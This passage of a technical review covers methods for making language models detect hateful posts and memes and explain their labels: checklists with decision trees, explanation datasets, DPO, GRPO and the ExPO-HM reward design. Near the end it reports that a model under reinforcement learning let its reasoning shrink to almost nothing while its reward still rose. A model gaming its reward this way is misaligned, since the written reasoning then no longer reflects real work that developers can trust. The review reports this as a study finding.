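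The largest gain was for a two-billion-parameter Qwen model that had done very badly with the direct question, calling almost every MHS comment hateful and scoring 0.22. Splitting the question removed 1,255 false alarms and raised the score to 0.58. In 96% of those corrections, the model still labeled the comment abusive but answered that it did not target anyone's identity.

Moving the threshold is simpler than splitting the question and can often work as well. For three of the models, Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts per dataset to choose a better threshold for the direct question. Split questions did significantly better than the new threshold in one of nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. On HateXplain, for example, Laya scored 0.733 with the direct question, 0.775 with split questions and 0.795 with the direct question and a new threshold.

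### When the annotators answered the same questions

Splitting the question in two worked better on the TikTok comments, probably because the human annotators had labeled them the same way. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* first gave annotators a single overall question, and their agreement score was only 0.175. The researchers then asked whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes, and agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though on a slightly different scale.

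GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments when asked a single question and 21.8% when asked the annotators' two questions. The annotators labelled 21.7% of the evaluation sample hostile. That match is closer than it should be because the researchers deliberately included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the single question. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels provide better evidence. They outperformed classifiers trained on human labels only when GPT-5.2 had answered the two questions.

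Paschalides and colleagues, by contrast, had to write their own questions and rules from published definitions, and the annotators may have decided differently. But using the annotators' own questions doesn't guarantee good answers. Qwen3.5 answered the annotators' two questions about TikTok comments and still flagged over 30% of the comments.

### Ten questions and a learned rule

Instead of fixing the rule in advance, researchers can learn it from labelled posts. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, drew up ten yes-or-no questions from the definitions of international organisations and online platforms. The questions ask whether the text

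- targets a protected group
- is hostile or derogatory
- contains a slur
- dehumanises or vilifies the group
- blames it for society's problems
- calls for discrimination or exclusion
- threatens or wishes harm
- encourages or endorses violence
- expresses the writer's own view, as opposed to a quotation or satire
- would make members of the group feel attacked

The model answers each question in a separate request, giving a short justification before its yes or no. Each request includes guidance and a few examples, but no request asks whether the text is hate speech. The ten answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no branches, is trained on a labelled dataset to turn each combination into a label.

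The checklist clearly beat a direct zero-shot question, even when the tree was trained on other datasets. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain, from 0.686 to 0.796 on MHS and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. Splitting the question may not explain the whole gain, because the tree was trained on human labels while the direct question came without examples. The scoring may also have lowered the direct question's AUC. Girón and colleagues measured the model's probability of "yes" after it had written its justification, when that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, and such extreme scores rank posts poorly.

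Fine-tuning is a tougher comparison. The table gives AUC for the checklist with Gemma-27B, the same model fine-tuned on the labels, and the much smaller ModernBERT. The Stormfront dataset contains posts from a white supremacist forum. The last column averages the four datasets that the system did not learn from.

| Learned from | System | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | Checklist | 0.846 | 0.870 |
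| MHS | Gemma-27B, fine-tuned | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| MHS | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.877 | 0.751 |
| HateXplain | Checklist | 0.837 | 0.883 |
| HateXplain | Gemma-27B, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| HateXplain | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.859 | 0.680 |
| Stormfront | Checklist | 0.900 | 0.846 |
| Stormfront | Gemma-27B, fine-tuned | 0.950 | 0.862 |
| Stormfront | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.856 | 0.694 |

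On the dataset used for training, the checklist scores 5 to 8 points below fine-tuned Gemma. On other datasets the two score close to each other, and both score far higher than ModernBERT. Across all eight language models and three training sets, the fine-tuned version did better on unfamiliar datasets in 16 of 24 cases.

Girón and colleagues nevertheless describe the checklist as more robust, because they measure robustness by dividing a system's score on other datasets by its score on the dataset it learned from. A low score on that first dataset raises the ratio. After learning from MHS, the checklist with Llama-8B has a ratio of 110% and the fine-tuned model has 99.5%, but the fine-tuned model's average AUC on the other datasets is higher, at 0.887 against 0.816.

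### What the learned rule adds

A decision tree learned from labelled posts can give the right label even when the model answers a question wrongly. Suppose the model wrongly answers that the spoons post targets no group, but correctly answers that it is derogatory, expresses the writer's own view and would make members of a group feel attacked. The fixed rule labels the post not hateful because of the one wrong answer. The tree labels it hateful if 70 of every 100 training posts with the same combination of answers are hateful. A platform can also use that 70% as a score and set its own threshold.

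The trees relied mainly on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, the writer's own view and incitement. They made little use of the questions about a protected target and hostile content, the two conditions in the fixed rule. Girón and colleagues suggest that these two questions add little once the others are answered, since a text can hardly dehumanise a group without targeting it. Another possible reason is that the models answered these two questions unreliably, but checking this would require human answers to each question.

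The tree also picks up some of a dataset's conventions. In one MHS comment that quotes a song lyric, the model found slurs and a wish for harm but answered that the writer was not endorsing them. The tree labelled the comment "not hateful" with a probability of only 0.51, so nearly half of the training comments that followed the same path must have had a "hateful" label. This comment also had a "hateful" label, and the annotators evidently did not treat quotation as a reliable excuse.

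However, the tree can learn only conventions that the ten answers express. Another MHS comment calls people dirty, using the everyday variant of a racial slur, and is labeled "not hateful". The checklist flagged it, and Girón and colleagues consider the label a clear mistake, but the annotators may have read the comment as ordinary speech among Black Americans. None of the ten questions asks whether the writer belongs to the group, so the tree could not learn that distinction from any number of labels.

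## Training models to explain and label together

Training the language model itself avoids the limits of a fixed checklist. The model can learn any pattern in the labels while also learning to write explanations. Learning to explain should help it label correctly if a good explanation leads to the right label. Testing this requires training the same model on the same labels with and without explanations, and few studies make that comparison cleanly.

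### Explanations as training data

In an early attempt, *HARE* (2023), Yang, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 expand annotators' brief notes into connected explanations and trained models on the results. Nghiem and Daumé report that this improved the models' labels. They built their own dataset, HateCOT, in a similar way from eight existing datasets, including Dynamic, MHS and SBIC. HateCOT has 52,137 examples, apparently about 17,400 posts with three explanations each.

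A Llama 2 model trained on four times as many harmful posts as harmless ones averaged a macro-F1 of 0.50 on three other datasets. With equal numbers it averaged 0.64, so Nghiem and Daumé balanced the final training data.

They then trained five open models on HateCOT and tested them on datasets it does not include. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved on its untrained score by 24% on HateCheck, 26% on HateXplain and 10% on Latent Hatred. The 13-billion-parameter version improved by 28%, 119% and 10%. The 119% gain on HateXplain reflects a low starting score. Even after training on the whole of HateXplain, this model scored only 0.72, so its untrained score must have been about 0.33 or lower, which is no better than guessing.

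Training taught the two smallest models, with 780 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to write explanations, which they could not do before. But on almost all the test sets, they labelled worse than the untrained versions that gave only a label. A three-billion-parameter model, COT-T5-XL, labelled better on some datasets and worse on others. Nghiem and Daumé point out that step-by-step reasoning tends to help larger models more in other tasks too.

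Crowdworkers also compared explanations from before and after training, on posts where both versions of a model had chosen the same label. For COT-T5-XL, most raters preferred the new explanation on 44 of 50 posts. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama, they preferred it on only 28 of 50, which could easily be chance. Training changed this model's labels a great deal and its explanations very little, as we would expect if labelling was its weaker skill. However, the comparison leaves out every post where training changed the label, and explanations probably changed most on those posts.

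### What labels teach without explanations

*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) describes HIPPO, which gives an idea of how much a model can learn from labelled data alone. HIPPO is a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. For classification, HIPPO is prompted to output only the answer, so it writes no reasons.

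They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. Fifteen are classification tasks, and in the other two the model rewrites toxic text or picks out the toxic passages. To test how well it handles unfamiliar data, they also trained a separate version for each test dataset, leaving that dataset out of training. Scores are out of 100 and mostly macro-F1.

| | Average of 17 tasks | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
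| No training | 50.4 | 46.8 |
| Trained on the other datasets only | 56.4 | 60.1 |
| Trained on all 36 datasets | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained on the test dataset only | 68.0 | 69.1 |

Labels from other datasets added 6 points on average, and labels from the test dataset added another 14. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the dataset, which fits the earlier evidence that trained classifiers learn the conventions of one group of annotators. On HateXplain, training on that dataset alone did about as well as training on all 36 datasets.

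Training on other datasets can even make a model's labels worse. When Edman and colleagues left the test dataset out of training, the model did worse on six tasks than it did with no training. Three of those tasks involve deciding whether a text has a specific target. In one of the three datasets, about half of the training texts have one, while in the other two at least 85% do, so a model that learns from one dataset how often to expect a target will be wrong about another.

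The untrained scores are probably lower than they could be, because the prompts were unoptimised and contained no definitions. Edman and colleagues left reasoning out because they knew of no hate speech data with annotated reasoning, and they considered language models too poor at detecting hate speech to generate the reasoning. HateCOT avoids part of this problem by giving GPT-3.5 the correct label.

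### Arguments for wrong labels as training material

SMARTER, the method of Nghiem and colleagues, needs far fewer labels than HIPPO. It also makes use of the models' willingness to argue for any label. The main stage has five steps:

1. Train a model on HateCOT.
2. Draw the same number of labelled posts from each category, at most 256, and train the model further on these posts with their labels and explanations.
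3. Have the model explain why each post deserves its correct label, and why it deserves each of the wrong ones.
4. Pair an explanation of the correct label, as the preferred answer, with an explanation of a wrong label for the same post, as the rejected answer.
5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

HateXplain therefore supplies at most 768 posts, or 6% of its training data, while the six categories of implicit hate supply 1,536, or more than half of their training data.

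Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before this step, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Nghiem and colleagues set to 0.1.

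For the spoons post, the preferred answer might explain the hint about theft and end with the label "hateful", while the rejected one treats the post as a joke about cutlery and ends with "not hateful". When training starts, π and π₀ are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the number inside the brackets becomes 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49.

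Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, so the prompt cannot reveal the label. The model learns that a fluent argument for the wrong label is a bad answer when nobody asked for it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shows it only good answers. The pairing seems to matter, because a related method that used no pairs and marked each explanation as acceptable or unacceptable did not help on HateXplain and lowered the score on the other two tasks.

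On HateXplain, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.52 without training, 0.58 after the first two steps and 0.64 after DPO. The final score is higher than that of any commercial model in the same study, but well below the 0.72 that Llama reached when trained on all the labels without explanations. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of COT-T5-XL, here called T5.

| | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
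|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 posts per category, with explanations | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| T5, 256 posts per category, with explanations | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| T5, the same, but Llama explained half of the posts | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Llama, all posts, labels only | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| T5, all posts, labels only | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Latent Hate, both models did better when trained on 768 posts with explanations than when trained on the whole training set without them. The balance of categories is a likelier reason than the explanations. The test set has 400 posts from each category, and the small training set is also balanced, but the full training set has few examples of explicit hate. A model trained on the full set will learn to predict explicit hate rarely, so it will miss some of it on a balanced test.

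In HateCOT, Nghiem and Daumé reported a similarly surprising result. T5 scored 0.56 on Implicit Hate after training on 256 posts per category with explanations, but only 0.38 after training on all the labels without them. In the later study, the same kind of training on all the labels gave 0.64, so the earlier comparison probably had a weak baseline.

Neither study trained a model on the same small set of posts with labels alone, so we cannot tell how much of Llama's 0.64 comes from the explanations and how much from the 768 labelled posts.

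In a second stage, Nghiem and colleagues trained T5 on explanations that Llama had written for the correct labels, and T5's score on HateXplain rose to 0.66, four points higher than with its own explanations. When Llama was fine-tuned on T5's explanations, its HateXplain score fell from 0.63 to 0.58, but its Latent Hate score rose from 0.62 to 0.66. The labels were correct in every case, which suggests that the wording or content of the explanations had some effect. With 1,200 test posts, though, differences of this size are only just larger than chance would produce.

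### Explaining first after training on memes

The comparison is closer on the Hateful Memes dataset, because Mei and colleagues trained the same two models both to label directly and to explain before labeling. The models are the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images as well as text. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

| | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
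| Fine-tuned on labels, outputs only the label | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuned on labels, explains first | 62.3 | 74.5 |
| DPO, explains first | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| GRPO, explains first | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| ExPO-HM, explains first | 74.7 | 81.1 |

Explaining before labeling lowered the smaller model's score by about nine points. The larger model's score fell by half a point, which is too small a change to be meaningful on a test of 1,000 memes. Before ExPO-HM, explanations did not improve either model's labels. The model in the second row was trained without explanations. Mei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own explanations that had led to the right label, but this consistently worked less well than fine-tuning on labels.

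DPO did badly in Mei and colleagues' study, although it had helped in SMARTER. Mei and colleagues let the model answer freely, then preferred answers with the right label and rejected the others, so a meme gives a preference pair only if the model sometimes labels it correctly and sometimes wrongly. SMARTER can produce pairs for every post because it also asks for arguments for wrong labels.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. It compares several answers to the same question. If r is the reward for one answer, that answer's advantage is

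A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The basic version rewards an answer for following the required format and for giving the right label.

Suppose the model gives eight answers about one meme, all in the right format, and six of them have the right label. The average reward for the label is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer with the right label has an advantage of 0.58, and each with the wrong label has an advantage of −1.73. If three of the six answers with the right label explain the meme incorrectly, they still receive 0.58, the same as the other three. If all eight answers have the same label, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that meme.

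Mei and colleagues identify two faults. The first is that a reward for a yes-or-no answer contains too little information to guide the reasoning before it. The second is that the explanations often fail to name the group under attack or the kind of attack. After GRPO, the 7B model's F1 score was only 18 for recognising mockery and 12 for recognising claims that a group is inferior. A model that misses the mockery in a cruel meme can easily describe the meme as light-hearted and then label it harmless.

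### A policy manual and a reward for being decisive

Mei and colleagues modelled ExPO-HM on the training of human moderators, who study a rulebook before they judge cases. It has three parts.

The model first learns from a policy manual, which a person makes by rewriting the dataset's annotation guidelines as a short list with a description of each item. Hateful Memes has one list of seven kinds of attack, such as dehumanising, mocking and excluding people, and another of five protected characteristics. The model sees a meme with a list and learns to output the items that apply, or "benign". It writes no explanations at this stage.

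The next stage is GRPO, which starts with the harder questions. In the first half of this stage, the model explains each meme and then names the kind of attack or the target, with partial credit for partly correct answers. In the second half, these questions alternate with the simpler question of whether the meme is hateful.

The last part is an extra reward based on conditional decision entropy, which measures how undecided the model still is after writing its explanation. With x for the meme, e for the explanation and d for the label, it is

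H(d | e, x) = −Σ p(d | e, x) log p(d | e, x)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. With two labels and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 when the model considers both equally likely and close to 0 when it is almost certain. To measure it for a whole dataset, Mei and colleagues sample 16 explanations per meme and average the results.

The reward depends on both entropy and correctness. A right answer earns the full 0.2 if the entropy is at most 0.1 and nothing if it is 0.5 or more, with a sliding scale in between. For a wrong answer the scale runs the other way, and an entropy of 0.1 or less brings a penalty of 0.05. Calculated from this rule, some typical rewards are:

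| Probability of the chosen label | Entropy | Extra reward if right | Extra reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.20 |

A hesitant wrong answer earns a larger bonus than a hesitant right one, but the right answer still earns more in total because the correct label is worth 1.

The entropy reward doesn't measure whether the explanation is accurate, so an explanation that misreads the meme still receives the full reward if it leaves the model certain of the right label. ExPO-HM correctly labelled a meme that showed a picture of dogs with the caption "a group of men". The explanation mentioned that the meme degrades men, but also called it an example of prejudice against animals.

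### Which part of ExPO-HM did what

Mei and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the 7B model. The explanation scores are GPT-4o mini's marks out of 10.

| | Hateful or not | Kind of attack | Target | Explanation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| With detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
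| With the entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

Training with the manual raised the model's score for recognising kinds of attack by nearly ten points but barely improved the yes-or-no label. That label improved mainly in the two later steps, by 2.6 and 2.7 points. Each of those gains is about as large as chance could produce on 1,000 memes, but the overall gain of 6.6 points is larger than that. The manual also removed most of the model's indecision before training began to reward decisiveness.

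The later steps nevertheless depend on what comes before them. Mei and colleagues ran the rest of the training, including the entropy reward, after five different preparations:

| Preparation | Final macro-F1 | Final explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 5.2 |
| Hateful-or-not labels | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| Detailed labels | 78.9 | 5.6 |
| Human-written explanations | 79.2 | 5.7 |
| Detailed labels with the policy manual | 81.1 | 6.2 |

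The model scored below simple direct labelling (75.0) when it had no preparation or was prepared with only yes-or-no labels. Human-written explanations helped about as much as a list of categories. This supports the diagnosis that the model lacked the policy's concepts and suggests that it can learn them from labels as well as from prose.

Explaining first may not have been necessary. The model that labelled directly did not have the manual or the mixture of questions, and it might also have improved with both. RA-HMD, an earlier system that labels directly and also consults similar memes, scored 80.2 on Hateful Memes. ExPO-HM scored 0.9 points higher, which could be due to chance, although it also led by 1.3 points on a set of misogynistic memes and by 0.9 on memes about LGBTQ+ people.

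The entropy reward should also make a model less certain when it is wrong, but it only partly succeeded. After ExPO-HM, entropy averaged 0.048 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones. The model was therefore less certain when it was wrong, but 0.048 is still well inside the range that the reward treats as overconfident. With GRPO alone, the model had been slightly more certain when it was wrong than when it was right. The 7B model's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.16, about as much as its error rate on Hateful Memes did, so most of that improvement may come from being right more often. The 3B model's calibration error fell further, from 0.39 to 0.23.

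### Better explanations or better labels

With GRPO alone, the label followed from the explanation in 96% of answers, and ExPO-HM raised that share to 100%. Contradictions between the two were never the main problem. A macro-F1 of 74.5 on a balanced test means about a quarter of the labels were wrong. If only 4% of answers were incoherent, at least a fifth of all answers must have combined a wrong label with an explanation that supported it, and better agreement between the two could not have corrected those.

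The rise in explanation scores from 5.2 to 6.2 is harder to interpret, because these scores cover only hateful memes and partly measure labelling as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives an average of 7 when the label is right and 2 when it is wrong. A model that labels 65% of the hateful memes correctly then averages 5.25, and one that labels 80% correctly averages 6.0. Better labelling could therefore produce most of a one-point rise even if the model's explanations of correctly labelled memes did not improve.

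Human ratings of helpfulness rose as well, from 1.6 to 2.2 out of 4, but the human raters could see the label too. A rating of 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. ExPO-HM's explanations are also short. Answers to the yes-or-no question averaged 28 tokens with GRPO alone, and putting the detailed questions first raised that to 52.

Both versions mislabeled some memes. One shows a person with the caption "potato is my favorite color of the alphabet", which mocks people with intellectual disabilities. Both versions interpreted it as harmless wordplay. Another meme jokes about trash and a garbage collector. Both versions interpreted the caption as ordinary political comment and missed that "trash" meant the people in the picture. Mei and colleagues attribute such errors to missing background knowledge and to meanings that take several steps to work out.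 They suggest giving the model relevant facts from outside sources.

### A second study of the same memes

In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (June 2026), Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues reached similar results with a different method. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a newer reasoning model. It writes its reasoning, then the label, then an explanation for the reader, so the explanation cannot influence the label.

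Training began with fine-tuning on labels and explanations. Some versions also included the types of attack and protected groups, or reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written after being given the labels. The next stage used GRPO, with a reward that gave the most weight to the format and the label, and less to whether the explanation was about 100 words long and resembled the reference text. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100 on 2,000 memes from Hateful Memes.

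| | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Labels only, related model without reasoning | 77 |
| Labels and explanations | 75 |
| With kinds of attack and protected groups | 77 |
| With GPT-4.1's reasoning | 78 |
| With GRPO | 79 |
| With a reward for sufficiently long reasoning | 80 |

Again, adding explanations alone gave no advantage over training on labels, and the model outperformed the label-only model only after more detailed labels and reinforcement learning. GRPO without prior fine-tuning reached only 75. These scores are not comparable with ExPO-HM's because the test memes differ and a smaller share of them are hateful. The lead over the label-only model also comes from single training runs of two different versions of Qwen, and the label-only version was trained without the detailed labels.

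Training included a reward for longer reasoning because, without it, the model's reasoning became shorter and sometimes almost empty while its total reward kept rising. Evidently the model could earn most of the reward without reasoning at length. Rewarding longer reasoning raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.0%, or 16 more memes labeled correctly out of 2,000, which is weak evidence that written reasoning produces better labels.

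Kmainasi and colleagues found more mixed results on Arabic memes, which the model had to sort into propaganda and three other categories. Their best model that both explained and labeled had a slightly higher macro-F1 than a label-only model (0.612 against 0.594) but lower accuracy (72.8% against 76.6%).

### The cost in labels

All these methods reduce the shortfall of zero-shot labelling, but they require training examples, so they are no longer zero-shot. ExPO-HM was trained on 8,500 labelled memes, many of which also had labels for the kind of attack and the target. The training took about four hours on eight high-end processors, which is little work compared with collecting the labels. SMARTER needs only hundreds of posts, but they must come from the dataset or platform being labelled.

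A platform that has such labels can also train a model to label directly, without explanations, and current evidence suggests it would lose little or no accuracy. The stronger reason to train a model to explain as well as label is that the explanations are useful to moderators and users. Mei and colleagues cite a study in which structured explanations made moderators faster, and users may want to know why a platform removed their post.

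Training also ties a model to one policy. If the platform decides that "white men are trash" now counts as hate speech, it can add a sentence to a zero-shot model's prompt, though the model may not apply it reliably, while a trained model may need newly labeled training data. Training can also affect other languages. After full training on English data, HIPPO generally classified text in other languages worse than the untrained model did, but a version trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset did about as well as the untrained model.

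Kmainasi and colleagues continued training their model without labels. They collected 2,000 memes on which it gave inconsistent answers, had it answer each one several times, and rewarded answers that agreed with the majority. Macro-F1 rose by 1.5 points on the Arabic memes but fell by one point on Hateful Memes. There, the model caught 64.4% of hateful memes, down from 72.9%, and passed 92.2% of harmless ones, up from 87.5%. It had leaned towards "not hateful" from the start, so that answer often won the majority vote, and rewarding it strengthened the bias.
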